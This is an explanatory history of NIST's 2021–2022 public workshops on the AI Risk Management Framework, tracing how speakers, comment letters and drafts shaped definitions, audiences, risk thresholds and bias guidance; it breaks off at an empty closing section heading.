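# NIST's Three Public Workshops on the AI Risk Management Framework, 2021–2022

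## Why NIST held the workshops and who took part

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first finished version, AI RMF 1.0, on 26 January 2023, after about 18 months of work. In that time it held three public online workshops, in October 2021, March 2022 and October 2022. Panels of company staff, academics, campaigners and officials discussed what counts as an AI risk, who the framework was for, and how to measure whether a system is trustworthy.

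NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its scientists work on measurement and technical standards, and this work has included testing automated fingerprint matching since the 1960s. As a non-regulatory agency, NIST has no power to make companies follow its guidance, and this shaped much of how it wrote the AI RMF.

### The instruction from Congress

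Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. Under the text now in the U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 278h–1*, NIST's director had two years to "work to develop" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, in collaboration with public and private organisations, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Version 1.0 came 25 days after that period ended on 1 January 2023, though the law's wording is looser than a requirement to publish by that date.

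Congress also specified some of the framework's contents. NIST had to supply standards, guidelines and best practices for building and assessing trustworthy systems and reducing their risks. It also had to set common definitions for properties such as explainability, privacy, robustness and fairness, provide case studies, and align the framework with international standards "as appropriate". NIST could not require anyone to use a particular technology product.

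In that part of the law, Congress asked for collaboration but left its form to NIST and did not mention workshops. In July 2021 NIST issued a Request for Information (RFI), a public call for written views on what the framework should contain. In a follow-up notice in the Federal Register, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), NIST promised an open process that would include public workshops. Elham Tabassi, who led the project, explained the reasoning in *Trustworthy AI*, her written testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2022. She argued that open methods produce guidance that people trust and therefore use, which is about the only way an agency without enforcement powers can have influence. She likened the AI RMF to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework, two earlier voluntary guides that also set out outcomes for organisations to aim at.

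The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Response to "Request for Information"* pointed out that NIST's earlier frameworks had mostly dealt with one kind of digital risk each, whereas Congress had in effect asked for a way of managing digital risks in general. Lawmakers also had wide expectations, and few measurement scientists could cover all of this alone. At the hearing where Tabassi testified, transcribed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), Representative Haley Stevens spoke of biased decisions about credit and housing. Eddie Bernice Johnson, who chaired the full committee, wrote that such bias often comes from people and organisations as well as from technology, so the solution was not purely technical.

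NIST had also used this method before. From August 2020 it ran workshops on trustworthiness, bias, explainability and the measurement of AI, and it wrote in *A Report to Congress* (March 2022) that they had contributed significantly to its publications and plans. On explainability, for example, it released a draft paper, collected comments, and then held a workshop in January 2021 to discuss the issues raised in the comments. NIST repeated this cycle several times for the AI RMF.

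### From the first request to version 1.0

The main dates, from NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) and the notices that accompanied each draft, are these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2021 | The National AI Initiative Act became law |
| 29 July 2021 | NIST issued the RFI |
| 15 September 2021 | The RFI closed; NIST had moved the deadline from 19 August after requests for more time |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop |
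| 13 December 2021 | NIST published the concept paper, an eight-page outline of the framework |
| 17 March 2022 | NIST published the initial draft, the first full text |
| 29–31 March 2022 | Second workshop |
| 29 April 2022 | Written comments on the initial draft closed |
| 18 August 2022 | NIST published the second draft, with a draft Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions |
| 29 September 2022 | Written comments on the second draft closed |
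| 18–19 October 2022 | Third workshop |
| 26 January 2023 | NIST released AI RMF 1.0 |

NIST held the first workshop in October 2021, more than seven weeks before it released the concept paper, so participants had no outline of the framework to react to. They had a brief NIST summary of the responses to the RFI and a draft taxonomy of AI risks. NIST (2021) had told them in July that they could help develop the outline. At the March and October 2022 workshops, participants had a full draft and could criticise its wording.

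The framework's Core lists outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In NIST's short descriptions for the March 2022 panels, Govern means building a culture of risk management inside an organisation. Map means establishing the context of an AI system and framing its risks, Measure means analysing and tracking those risks, with or without numbers, and Manage means acting on them. A bank with an automated loan screener, for example, would use Map to work out who might wrongly be denied a loan, Measure to compare error rates across groups of applicants, and Manage to decide whether to repair, restrict or drop the system. It would use Govern to settle who at the bank answers for those decisions.

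### Format and attendance

Anyone could register, and NIST's event pages mention no fee. Each day ran from 11 a.m. to about 4 p.m. Eastern time and consisted mostly of panels, in which a moderator questioned two to five guests for up to about an hour. According to NIST's event page for October 2021, participants could put questions to NIST, answer a poll on who would use the framework, and talk to NIST staff on Slack, a messaging service, during breaks and after hours. The two 2022 workshops had online forums alongside the panels. After the March event, NIST posted recordings and announced them in *Initial Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a bulletin in which it also reminded readers to send written comments.

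More than 800 people joined the first day of the October 2021 workshop, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Workshop Attracts 800+* (2021). NIST's public record has no attendance figure for the other two workshops, so it is unknown whether interest grew or shrank over the year. Their event pages don't give one, and neither does *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Tabassi's (2023) written testimony to the House. That testimony, given nine months after version 1.0 came out, puts a later NIST working group on generative AI at about 1,000 participants. NIST also didn't publish a breakdown of the 800 by employer or country.

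For the first two workshops, NIST suggested participants from government, industry and academia. For the third, NIST (2022) added civil society and encouraged "individuals and advocates from impacted communities" to attend.

### Who spoke

The invited speakers are far easier to trace than the audience because NIST published their names and employers. The figures here come from NIST's agendas for October 2021, March 2022 and October 2022. They include moderators and NIST staff, and each person counts once per workshop.

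| Type of speaker | Oct 2021 | Mar 2022 | Oct 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 12 | 14 | 16 | 42 |
| Trade association | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| University | 6 | 14 | 6 | 26 |
| Civil society, including think tanks | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| US government | 8 | 9 | 6 | 23 |
| (of whom NIST) | (3) | (7) | (6) | (16) |
| Foreign or international body | 2 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
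| All speakers | 40 | 55 | 35 | 130 |

The 130 appearances were by 112 people. Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement. For example, consultancies count as companies here, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts as a university body. One entry is uncertain because the printed agenda for March 2022 lists Razvan Amironesei under Google, while the web version, NIST's *Agenda*, lists him as an independent scholar.

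At the September 2022 hearing Randy Feenstra, the subcommittee's senior Republican, described the events as "multiple workshops for industry to provide input", but companies and trade associations supplied only about half of the speakers, excluding US officials: 16 of 32 in October 2021, 18 of 46 in March 2022 and 17 of 29 in October 2022. The academic share peaked in March mainly because NIST devoted the whole third day to bias in AI, when eight of the 14 university speakers appeared. By the third workshop the focus had shifted to putting the framework into practice, and the mix of speakers changed too. All four panellists on good governance worked for technology companies (Twitter, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft), as did their moderator (Salesforce).

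Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic was the only person from outside NIST to speak at all three workshops. He joined one panel on the technical characteristics of trustworthy systems and two on measurement. Microsoft staff filled six places across the three events, and Jen Gennai of Google spoke at the first and third. Credo AI, a start-up that sells tools for overseeing AI systems, also had a speaker each time, and its founder, Navrina Singh, testified beside Tabassi in Congress. Neither OpenAI nor Meta is on any of the three agendas. New York University is the only university on all three.

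No trade union or state or local government had a speaker. The Federal Reserve Board was the only federal regulator to take part, with one panellist in 2021. Most of the foreign guests came to one workshop, in March 2022. A Nigerian ministry official was the only speaker from an African body, and no Latin American or Chinese institution had a speaker.

People affected by AI decisions were represented at the workshops only by advocates, if at all. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sent speakers to the first and third workshops. But when NIST held a session in March 2022 on how biased AI in healthcare harms people, the two panellists came from CareJourney, a data company, and Geisinger, a hospital group. NIST later invited affected communities to attend, but the panellists in October 2022 were still mostly professionals.

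These counts cover only the speakers. The October 2021 workshop had forty speakers and an audience of more than 800, and a question from the audience may have influenced NIST's drafters more than an hour of panel discussion. The choice of panelists shows whom NIST wanted to hear from, but not how much influence they had.

### Telling what a workshop changed

Three kinds of evidence, of quite different strength, can connect a workshop to the next version of the text. The best is a statement by NIST that outside input led to a particular change. NIST knows why it redrafted a passage, but it also has an interest in showing that it listened, and its statements tend to be broad. MeriTalk (2022), a news site on government technology, reported that the second draft built on discussions at the March workshop and on feedback on the initial draft. From an account like that, readers can't tell whether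 a workshop speaker or a written comment prompted any given edit.

An attendee's report of what people said is weaker evidence of cause. The law firm Wiley published one about the March 2022 workshop, *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). Such a report can establish that someone raised a point in public, which matters where NIST published no minutes, but its writer cannot observe the drafting. Law firms also write for clients and choose points that will concern them.

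The weakest evidence is that somebody asked for a change and the next version contained it. NIST's staff may have already planned the change, or a dozen other people may have asked for it in writing.

The last possibility is serious because the written record is so large. When NIST released version 1.0, it reported about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations. No tally exists of the points people made aloud or typed into the forums. The same organisation could send a panellist, post in the forum and file a letter, and make the same request each time.

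The schedule makes workshop feedback and written comments even harder to separate. Comments on the initial draft stayed open for four weeks after the March 2022 workshop, so anyone who heard a persuasive argument there could repeat it in writing. In the autumn, the comment period closed before the third workshop opened, according to Wiley's *NIST Is Taking Critical Steps Towards an AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), although people could also save their feedback for the event, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022). A request that a panellist made on 18 October 2022 may well have already reached NIST in writing in September.

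## October 2021: what the framework should cover

On 15 October 2021, four days before the first workshop, NIST gave participants two papers to read, including an analysis of the 106 responses to the RFI. Respondents wanted shared terms for AI risk, attention to AI's effects on society, and better metrics. They also offered many views on how NIST should structure the framework and handle governance. The endnotes of the analysis don't appear to match its quotations, so the original letters are a more reliable source for who wrote what.

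The other paper was NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a draft that sorted AI risks into groups. In the RFI, NIST had listed eight "characteristics" of trustworthy AI: accuracy, explainability and interpretability, reliability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and mitigation of harmful bias. It had also listed three "principles": transparency, fairness, and accountability. Some respondents found the distinction unclear. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Request for Information* (2021) asked whether privacy was a characteristic or a principle. UC Berkeley's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2021) also asked NIST to explain the difference. NIST wrote the taxonomy partly to clarify this distinction.

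### The draft taxonomy

NIST sorted the properties by how much human judgement it takes to assess them. Technical attributes require the least, because developers can in principle measure them automatically. A model is accurate if it captures a relationship that exists in its training data, and developers can check for problems by comparing its performance on that data and on data they held back. It is reliable if small changes to the input don't change the output. It is robust if it works in settings beyond its training, and resilient if it withstands attacks and unexpected conditions.

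NIST classed explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias as socio-technical attributes, which depend on how people perceive a system and what they will accept. Explainability is about whether users understand how a model works, while interpretability is about whether they can tell what its output means for their decision. A loan officer might understand how a model weighs income against debt but not know whether a particular score justifies refusing the loan.

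Safety is surprising in this group, since the OECD and EU principles that NIST cited both pair it with robustness. NIST argued that people have to decide how safe is safe enough. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, convenes panels of experts to set safety standards for innovative medical devices.

Guiding principles (fairness, accountability and transparency) are the hardest to measure. NIST wrote that there is no objective standard for ethical values because they rest on the norms and laws of particular societies. Engineers therefore have to translate them into requirements for each system. These properties can also conflict. For example, checking whether a system is fair often requires data that people consider private.

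NIST had not yet settled the sorting. Near the start of the taxonomy, it gave privacy as an example of a guiding principle and transparency as an example of how people perceive a system. The detailed lists a few pages later reversed the two, leaving the paper with two answers to the Chamber's question about privacy.

### Three days of panels

On the first day, panellists discussed what need the framework should meet. One panel asked what risk is and how organisations manage it today, and another compared industries such as finance and healthcare. The second day was about measuring trustworthiness, and NIST's agenda listed "agreement on taxonomy of risks" as part of the theme. On the third day, the panels discussed the framework's structure: what NIST could borrow from risk frameworks outside AI and from existing AI guidance, and whether to organise the framework around the stages of a system's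 life. The moderators of six panels then joined Tabassi to pull the discussions together.

NIST put recordings of the sessions online, according to podcast notes by ACT-IAC, a non-profit that brings together government and the technology industry. Few of the panellists' arguments made it into print, but the Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Director Maggie Little brings ethicist’s perspective to NIST’s first AI Risk Management* describes one. Little, who moderated a panel on managing trustworthy AI, argued in the closing session that standards for accuracy and standards for appropriate use are separate. She warned NIST not to let people conclude that a system which meets an accuracy standard is ethical to use anywhere. For instance, a face recognition system could identify people almost perfectly and still be wrong to install in a school.

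The best evidence for most of the other arguments is the letters that organisations had sent to NIST in August and September. One came from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies. John Miller, who co-signed it, sat on the workshop's governance panel.

### What the respondents disagreed about

Companies mostly wanted a catalogue of outcomes that each organisation could choose from. BlackBerry preferred this to "one-size-fits-all requirements". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said many uses of AI only improve business processes and carry little risk of harm, so heavy requirements would be unnecessary for them. It also thought ideas such as explainability and auditability were too immature for NIST to turn into requirements. ITI (2021) added that some risks can't yet be measured, and that prescriptive technical measures could slow adoption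 and keep new companies out.

EPIC's *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2021) makes the best case for firm requirements. EPIC, a privacy research group, argued that companies have little reason to spend money on compliance unless someone checks their work and can punish failures. It suggested fines, outside audits, and impact assessments before a system goes into use. It also wanted bans on emotion recognition and on systems that infer traits from people's physical features. EPIC said risk management could not make these products safe because the science behind them is wrong.

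NIST has no enforcement powers, so it could not have granted most of what EPIC asked for, though EPIC's point about incentives is still a good one. EPIC also asked that the framework not set a lower standard than the AI laws then under discussion, which was within NIST's power.

Respondents also disagreed about how far NIST could reuse existing methods. The Chamber noted that banks already follow SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing the risks of models, and asked NIST not to duplicate it. It also argued that many of the risks people associate with AI come from digital technology in general. A framework that fits into existing procedures is cheaper to adopt, and companies already have staff who know those procedures.

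ITI liked the form of the Cybersecurity Framework but doubted that NIST could fill in an AI version the same way, because the Cybersecurity Framework pointed to standards backed by decades of experience, and AI had few such standards. ITI also noted that risk depends heavily on use, since the same kind of algorithm can help a drone avoid collisions or help someone identify and track certain groups of people.

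UC Berkeley researchers argued that assessing a system's intended uses is not enough, because people will find other uses. They also worried that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 could fail in several industries at once. A bank's existing procedures could catch a faulty loan model but are unlikely to catch a fault the bank shares with hospitals and power companies.

The last dispute was about whose risks the framework should emphasise. NIST had already said that it meant risks to individuals, organisations and society, so the inclusion of people outside the organisation was settled. The case for starting with the organisation is practical, because managers act on risks that have a budget and a person responsible. That is why the Chamber wanted AI risk to become part of the risk management that businesses already do.

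EPIC wanted to start with the people whose data a system processes, since they can lose a home, a loan or a job because of its decisions. It called for notifying them, before processing where possible, and obtaining their consent where applicable. UC Berkeley added harms such as disinformation and political polarisation, which developers may see as outside their organisation's concern. An organisation that counts only its own losses could miss these harms because other people bear them.

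### What NIST put in the concept paper

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) on 13 December, less than eight weeks after the workshop. The paper lists eight attributes. The framework should be open and consensus-driven, clear, a source of common language, easy to use, suited to both general and sector-specific uses, voluntary and focused on outcomes, consistent with other approaches, and a living document that NIST can readily update.

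The RFI already contained a list of eight attributes very similar to these, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce used as headings in its September letter. NIST wrote that it had developed its attributes from feedback on the RFI and at the workshop, but the feedback could at most have confirmed or adjusted the existing list. "Common definitions" became "common language and understanding", and the attribute about general and sector-specific uses replaced one about adapting to many organisations.

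The influence of some letters is easier to trace. The Chamber had written that a voluntary framework could protect the trust "at the heart of AI-driven systems and business models", and the concept paper uses the same words in a nearly identical sentence. UC Berkeley had recommended that a diverse, multidisciplinary team "representing multiple departments of the organization" identify risks, with outside stakeholders involved. NIST used nearly the same wording in its notes on the Map function. Unless these passages share an older source, NIST's drafters took them from the letters. Spoken remarks are harder to trace, so the panels may also have had an effect, even without a similar match.

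On the main disputes, NIST chose a catalogue of outcomes and made the framework neutral between legal systems, so that organisations could use it under whatever laws applied to them. NIST based the structure on its own cybersecurity and privacy frameworks and drew on ISO 31000, a general international standard for risk management. But NIST agreed that AI brings unique challenges, including rare events with very large consequences.

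The Chamber had urged NIST to drop "avoiding risk" as a response, arguing that no technology can avoid risk altogether. NIST kept avoidance in its definition of the Manage function and wrote that organisations might decide to stop developing a system or not to deploy it. However, the paper's summary table omits the word "avoided" from the same definition.

NIST defined risk as a composite of an event's probability and its consequences, but did not say how to combine the two. A common method is to multiply them, so that a 1% chance of harming 1,000 people counts the same as certain harm to ten. Unusually, NIST included good consequences as well as bad ones. If a hospital's triage software would speed up treatment for most patients and delay it for a few, both effects would count.

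This definition makes organisations consider what they would lose by not using AI, and the Chamber had asked for explicit attention to benefits. But it fits poorly with the rest of the paper, because most of the options under the Manage function (avoiding, mitigating, sharing, transferring or accepting a risk) make little sense for a benefit. The definition also doesn't prevent an organisation from setting its own gains against other people's losses. The meaning of "risk" was in dispute again by March 2022.

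**Audiences.** NIST named three primary audiences: people who design or develop AI systems, people who use or deploy them, and people who evaluate or govern them. It added a fourth, people whom AI systems might harm or treat inequitably, and called them "a key motivating factor" for the guidance. This partly matches EPIC's position, but it gives affected people a different role from the other three groups. NIST also listed affected communities among the stakeholders who may take part in the work, "depending on the application".

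**Structure.** The framework would have three parts. The Core would divide each of its four functions into categories and then into more specific outcomes. NIST left the specific outcomes blank but offered some possible categories, including these:

| Function | Example of a category |
|---|---|
| Map | List the technical and socio-technical harms to individuals, organisations and society |
| Measure | Assess how likely events are and what their consequences would be |
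| Manage | Compare costs and benefits, including the cost of not using AI |
| Govern | Plan regular reviews of the risk process and say who is responsible for them |

Profiles would apply the Core to a particular setting. A hospital group and a bank, for example, could each choose the outcomes that mattered most to them. Implementation Tiers would describe whether an organisation had adequate processes, tools and skilled staff to manage its risks, though NIST later dropped the tiers. Both parts tended to favour the organisation's point of view, since users would choose priorities to suit their own "values, mission, or business needs and risks".

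In the concept paper, NIST left out most of the taxonomy that participants had discussed on the second day. It mentioned technical and socio-technical risks in one category and cited the taxonomy in a footnote, but did not list trustworthiness characteristics. ITI had warned NIST not to treat trustworthiness as a substitute for risk management. The omission is consistent with that advice, but the paper was an eight-page outline, and NIST may have left the list for later.

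### Why Govern came last

The workshop's effect is hard to isolate, and governance is one example. In the RFI, NIST had asked whether the framework should cover governance issues such as the make-up of development teams, monitoring, and ways for people to complain and obtain redress. ITI advised leaving these out of the first version, because it would already have to cover a wide range of risks, and listing them in a separate roadmap for later work.

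UC Berkeley, by contrast, wanted a comprehensive set of governance mechanisms, including independent audits, a complaints process and protection for whistleblowers. Its researchers argued that systems that continue to learn need monitoring after release because they can develop new risks. Credo AI's letter, *Credo AI Comments on NIST's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Davidson, 2021), also stressed the difficulty companies have in governing AI, although Credo AI had a commercial interest in the subject. Both ITI and Credo AI then had speakers on the workshop's governance panel.

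NIST rejected ITI's advice and made Govern one of the four functions. It also wrote that governance should be part of the other three. It conceded that Govern could have come first, but put it last "to emphasize its importance as a continual requirement" over a system's life. It worried that organisations would set up strong governance at the start and let it weaken as the system changed. The worry was sensible, but the order was a poor way to express it, since a reader could easily take the last item on a list for the last step or the least important one.

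NIST's example categories for Govern included diverse teams and regular reviews, but not complaints or redress, which would have mattered most to the people in its fourth audience. The panel may have persuaded NIST to give governance its own function, or NIST may have decided to after reading the letters. NIST (2021) credited both the RFI and the workshop when it announced the concept paper, but did not say what each had contributed. It later made Govern the first function.

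## March 2022: arguments over the initial draft

NIST published the initial draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), twelve days before the second workshop. The 20-page draft filled in many of the outcomes that the concept paper had left blank. Under Map, for instance, an organisation should understand how likely each harm is, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public reports of incidents.

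### What was in the draft

NIST brought back the three classes from its October 2021 taxonomy (technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles), which it had mostly left out of the concept paper. The classes contained the same items, but some definitions had changed. In October, NIST had called a model reliable if small changes to its input didn't change its output. It now treated that as a test of robustness, and called a model reliable if it consistently gave the same results.

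The audiences had also changed. NIST now named four stakeholder groups:

- **AI system stakeholders** commission, fund, build, buy or deploy systems. NIST expected them to be the main adopters of the framework.
- **Operators and evaluators** run systems, use their output or test them.
- **External stakeholders** include trade groups, standards bodies and advocacy groups.
- **The general public** experiences most of the benefits and harms.

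NIST had listed people whom AI might harm as a separate audience in the concept paper, but in the initial draft it included them in the general public. In January, Baeza-Yates, Chen and five other computing specialists had instead asked NIST, in *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper*, to require organisations to involve affected communities in identifying risks. Most of the seven belonged to the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. NIST wrote only that all four groups would "ideally" take part or have representatives.

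The same specialists had asked NIST to define AI broadly enough to include all automated decision-making. NIST instead defined it as "algorithmic processes that learn from data". Under this definition, the framework would cover a credit-scoring model trained on past loans, but not a program that refuses loans using rules an employee wrote.

### A shared vocabulary

According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2022), a Washington think tank, the need for common language came up throughout the workshop. One unnamed panellist argued that organisations need a complete taxonomy to define AI risks, work with each other and explain the risks to consumers. In *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*, the law firm Wiley also listed the need for common language first among the topics discussed, and added that NIST intended to keep working on it.

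The initial draft allowed two meanings of "robust," which could cause misunderstandings in practice. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that the seller calls robust, the seller may mean that small changes to an image don't affect the result, while the hospital may think the tool works on patients unlike those in the training data.

Several organisations also criticised the three classes in their letters. ITI (2022) argued that almost every aspect of AI systems has a socio-technical side, because people build and use these systems, so it made little sense to put only some characteristics under that heading. The ACM US Technology Policy Committee (2022) thought that computational bias belonged with the technical characteristics and that NIST had played down the technical side of safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) warned that a focus on characteristics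 could obscure a system's specific risks.

In August 2022, NIST published a second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, which replaced the three classes with seven characteristics. It described trustworthy AI as valid and reliable; safe; fair, with bias managed; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; and privacy-enhanced. Accuracy and robustness became part of "valid and reliable", and NIST took several definitions from an international standard. NIST also wrote that AI systems as a whole are socio-technical, which was close to ITI's argument.

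### Whether risk can be good

NIST had included good consequences in the concept paper's definition of risk. In the initial draft, it defined risk as how much a possible event could negatively affect someone, but then cited the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for the view that some risks are positive. Three pages later, it described trustworthiness and risk as "inversely related".

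The Bipartisan Policy Center pointed out a contradiction. If trustworthiness and risk are inversely related, making a system more trustworthy must reduce its risk. But if risk includes the chance of good outcomes, a more trustworthy system must also be less likely to produce them. For example, a hospital might improve a tool that reads scans so that it misses fewer tumours and raises fewer false alarms. The tool would be more trustworthy and less likely to cause harm, but also more likely to do good.

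This objection is correct, but NIST could easily fix the problem. The inverse relationship makes sense if "risk" means only the chance of harm, as it did in the draft's main definition. NIST had used the word in two senses, so it could choose one or find another word for good outcomes. ITI, which was pleased that NIST had included positive risk, suggested "opportunity". ITI and the Bipartisan Policy Center also asked NIST to distinguish "risk" from "impact".

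Some critics doubted the inverse relationship even for harmful risks. The ACM committee called it too reductionist and said it ignored the difference between what people perceive and what can be measured. In its comments on NIST's draft, the technology consultancy Avanade gave the example of an organisation increasing trust in a system simply by communicating better. But this example concerns people's trust in a system, which they can have even when the system doesn't deserve it.

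In the second draft, NIST answered the logical objection by removing the inverse relationship and writing only that making AI more trustworthy "can also contribute to a reduction of AI risks". It also restored the concept paper's broader definition of risk. But NIST still used terms loosely, writing about reducing risks as if they were all harmful and treating "impacts" and "consequences" as synonyms.

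Tabassi later defended the broad definition in an interview with Duane Pozza and Kat Scott of Wiley, *AI Risk Management* (2023). She said managing risk is as much about maximising benefits as about minimising harm.

### What counts as AI, and who the framework was for

Wiley reported that participants also discussed how hard it is to define "AI" and that NIST would consider the question. In April, the ACM committee repeated the request for a wider definition. It argued that opaque decision-making systems carry similar risks whether they learn from data or follow hand-written rules.

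In the second draft, NIST defined an "AI system" instead of AI, as an engineered or machine-based system that can generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. NIST adapted this definition from an ISO standard and a recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A system no longer had to learn from data, so the hand-written loan rules could count. According to Tabassi, NIST avoided defining AI because it is a scientific discipline whose definition has changed over about 65 years.

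A wider definition could mean more work for organisations. ITI warned that applying the framework to every AI system would be burdensome, and wanted organisations to choose which of their systems to include. The framework is voluntary, so they could already do this.

Workshop participants also discussed the framework's intended audience, according to Wiley, which did not report who took which side. In its letter, the Chamber argued that NIST's audience was too broad and that the framework's users were the people inside organisations who adopt, operate and evaluate AI. The Bipartisan Policy Center was more worried about people outside these organisations, and complained that NIST had given them no process for reporting their concerns.

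In August, NIST replaced the stakeholder groups with the OECD's term "AI actors", meaning people and organisations with an active role in the life of an AI system. The framework's primary audience was those who design, develop, deploy, buy, fund or govern AI. End users, affected people and advocacy groups had a "consultative role". This was close to the Chamber's position, but NIST also added an outcome under Govern that called for organisations to regularly use outside feedback when designing their systems. The OECD's term doesn't easily fit people who are refused a loan but never use the system, though NIST described them in its appendix on AI actors.

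The OECD's ideas could have reached NIST in several ways. Karine Perset of the OECD spoke at the workshop, and NIST put the OECD's system for classifying AI on the reading lists for two panels. ITI recommended the same system in writing, and Schuett and Anderljung (2022) also recommended it in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*.

Wiley also mentioned the "complex relationship between standards and regulations". A regulator can make a voluntary standard compulsory by citing it in a rule. The Chamber worried that NIST was making policy judgements through its list of characteristics. It wanted a framework flexible enough for organisations to fit in whatever standards lawmakers later adopted. The Bipartisan Policy Center thought existing rules on housing, insurance and employment might not protect people from AI, and asked NIST to collect the relevant laws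 and standards in one place.

NIST kept the framework neutral between legal systems. In the second draft, it stated more firmly that the AI RMF was not a compliance mechanism, but the first outcome under Govern was now for organisations to understand, manage and document their legal obligations.

### Who should set the limits

A risk threshold is a value that triggers action, such as an error rate at which a bank must stop using a loan model. NIST declined to set thresholds in the initial draft. It wrote that acceptable risk depends on context, and left the thresholds to organisations, industries, communities and regulators to set.

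The Chamber strongly agreed that organisations should define their own thresholds. The main argument for this approach, which ITI had made in 2021 and Tabassi would make later, is that risk depends on use. For example, people use voice recognition to talk to a home assistant, but doctors might use a patient's voice to help diagnose an illness. A single limit on errors would be too strict for the assistant or too lax for the diagnosis.

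The Bipartisan Policy Center noted that NIST had given organisations no criteria for deciding when a risk is too great, so they might misjudge their own systems. It contrasted this with the EU's proposed AI Act, which would ban some systems outright, but did not endorse either approach. The ACM committee was more critical and, like EPIC in 2021, doubted that market forces alone would control these risks.

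The committee proposed sorting systems into tiers. Systems that could endanger human life would be in the highest tier, and those used in areas such as hiring, credit and housing might come next. A system with a million users would need more safeguards than one with a thousand. Organisations would explain which tier their system belonged to and disclose which recommended precautions they had taken.

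ITI suggested a compromise in which NIST would publish criteria for judging how risky a use is but would not label particular uses as high-risk. One criterion could be whether a system deals with people. A program that analyses weather data, for instance, doesn't raise the privacy concerns of one that screens job applicants.

Tabassi's argument works against a single threshold for each technology, but it doesn't apply to these proposals, because ITI and the ACM committee wanted to judge systems by their use. NIST had a better reason for caution, since a measurement agency has no mandate to decide how much risk society should accept. But criteria like ITI's would have left that decision to others and still made it harder for a company to mistake a dangerous system for a safe one.

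NIST adopted neither proposal. In the second draft, released in August, it wrote about "risk tolerance" instead of thresholds and again set no level, but it was firmer about extreme cases. In March, it had written that an unacceptable risk raises the question of whether anyone should build or deploy the system at all. Now it wrote that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" where severe harm is happening, negative impacts are imminent or catastrophic risks are present.

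Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, noticed that the initial draft omitted the concept paper's passage on catastrophic risks, and they asked NIST to restore it. NIST brought back the subject but not the original wording, which had also mentioned the alignment of increasingly powerful AI. Organisations would still decide which of their own risks were the highest, so the Bipartisan Policy Center's concern was unresolved.

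The ACM's tiers differ from the concept paper's Implementation Tiers, which would have described an organisation's own processes and resources. NIST left the Implementation Tiers out of the initial draft and offered to add them later if stakeholders found them helpful. Baeza-Yates and colleagues had already written that they were unsure what the tiers were for. ITI, the Chamber and the Bipartisan Policy Center did not ask for them in their letters on the initial draft. NIST also left them out of the second draft and gave no reason in that draft, but a lack of demand would be enough to explain the omission.

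### The day on bias

The third day of the workshop was about bias. In mid-March NIST had published Special Publication 1270, a report on how to identify and manage bias in AI, which describes three kinds. Hiring software can have all of them:

- **Systemic bias** comes from the practices of institutions and society. If a company has mostly promoted men, its records may teach the software to prefer men.
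- **Computational and statistical bias** comes from data and algorithms, for example when the training data includes too few older applicants.
- **Human bias** affects how people build systems and interpret their output. A recruiter might see a low score and not bother to read the application.

Tabassi said that most discussion of bias focuses on the computational kind and neglects the other two. The panels on the third day covered a wider range of topics. NIST's agenda shows which questions it put to the panellists, but not what they concluded. Wiley gives the day only a sentence, and the Bipartisan Policy Center does not describe it.

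One panel asked "who and what gets counted" in datasets. NIST's three categories help explain why collecting more data doesn't always help. More data can correct a shortage of older applicants in a dataset, but more records of unfair promotions will only repeat the unfairness.

Another panel, with Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Cathy O'Neil of the auditing firm ORCAA and Kush Varshney of IBM, discussed how testing should reflect the setting where people use a system. In the second draft, NIST added a warning that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from real-world risks. It also asked organisations to show how a system performs in conditions similar to those where they will use it.

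The final panel discussed whether a "human in the loop", a person who checks or can overrule a system's output, solves the problem. The initial draft had mentioned human oversight only in passing, but NIST gave the subject a full box of text in August. It wrote that organisations often make experts responsible for oversight because they know the field, even though they had no part in developing the system and may be unable to supervise it. A doctor can judge a diagnosis, for example, but may not know when the software is likely to fail. The experts also have their own biases. NIST therefore recommended that organisations find out whether staff have the power and incentive to challenge a system, and consider records of how often and why they overrule it.

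The panel may have led to this addition, but NIST had chosen the topic itself. In the 2023 interview, Tabassi said NIST had started trying to set up evaluations with a human in the loop more than a year earlier, which would be around the time of the workshop or before it.

The second draft also clarified how bias relates to fairness, as ITI had requested. NIST explained that a system can make balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be unfair if people with disabilities can't use it.

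### Changes between the two drafts

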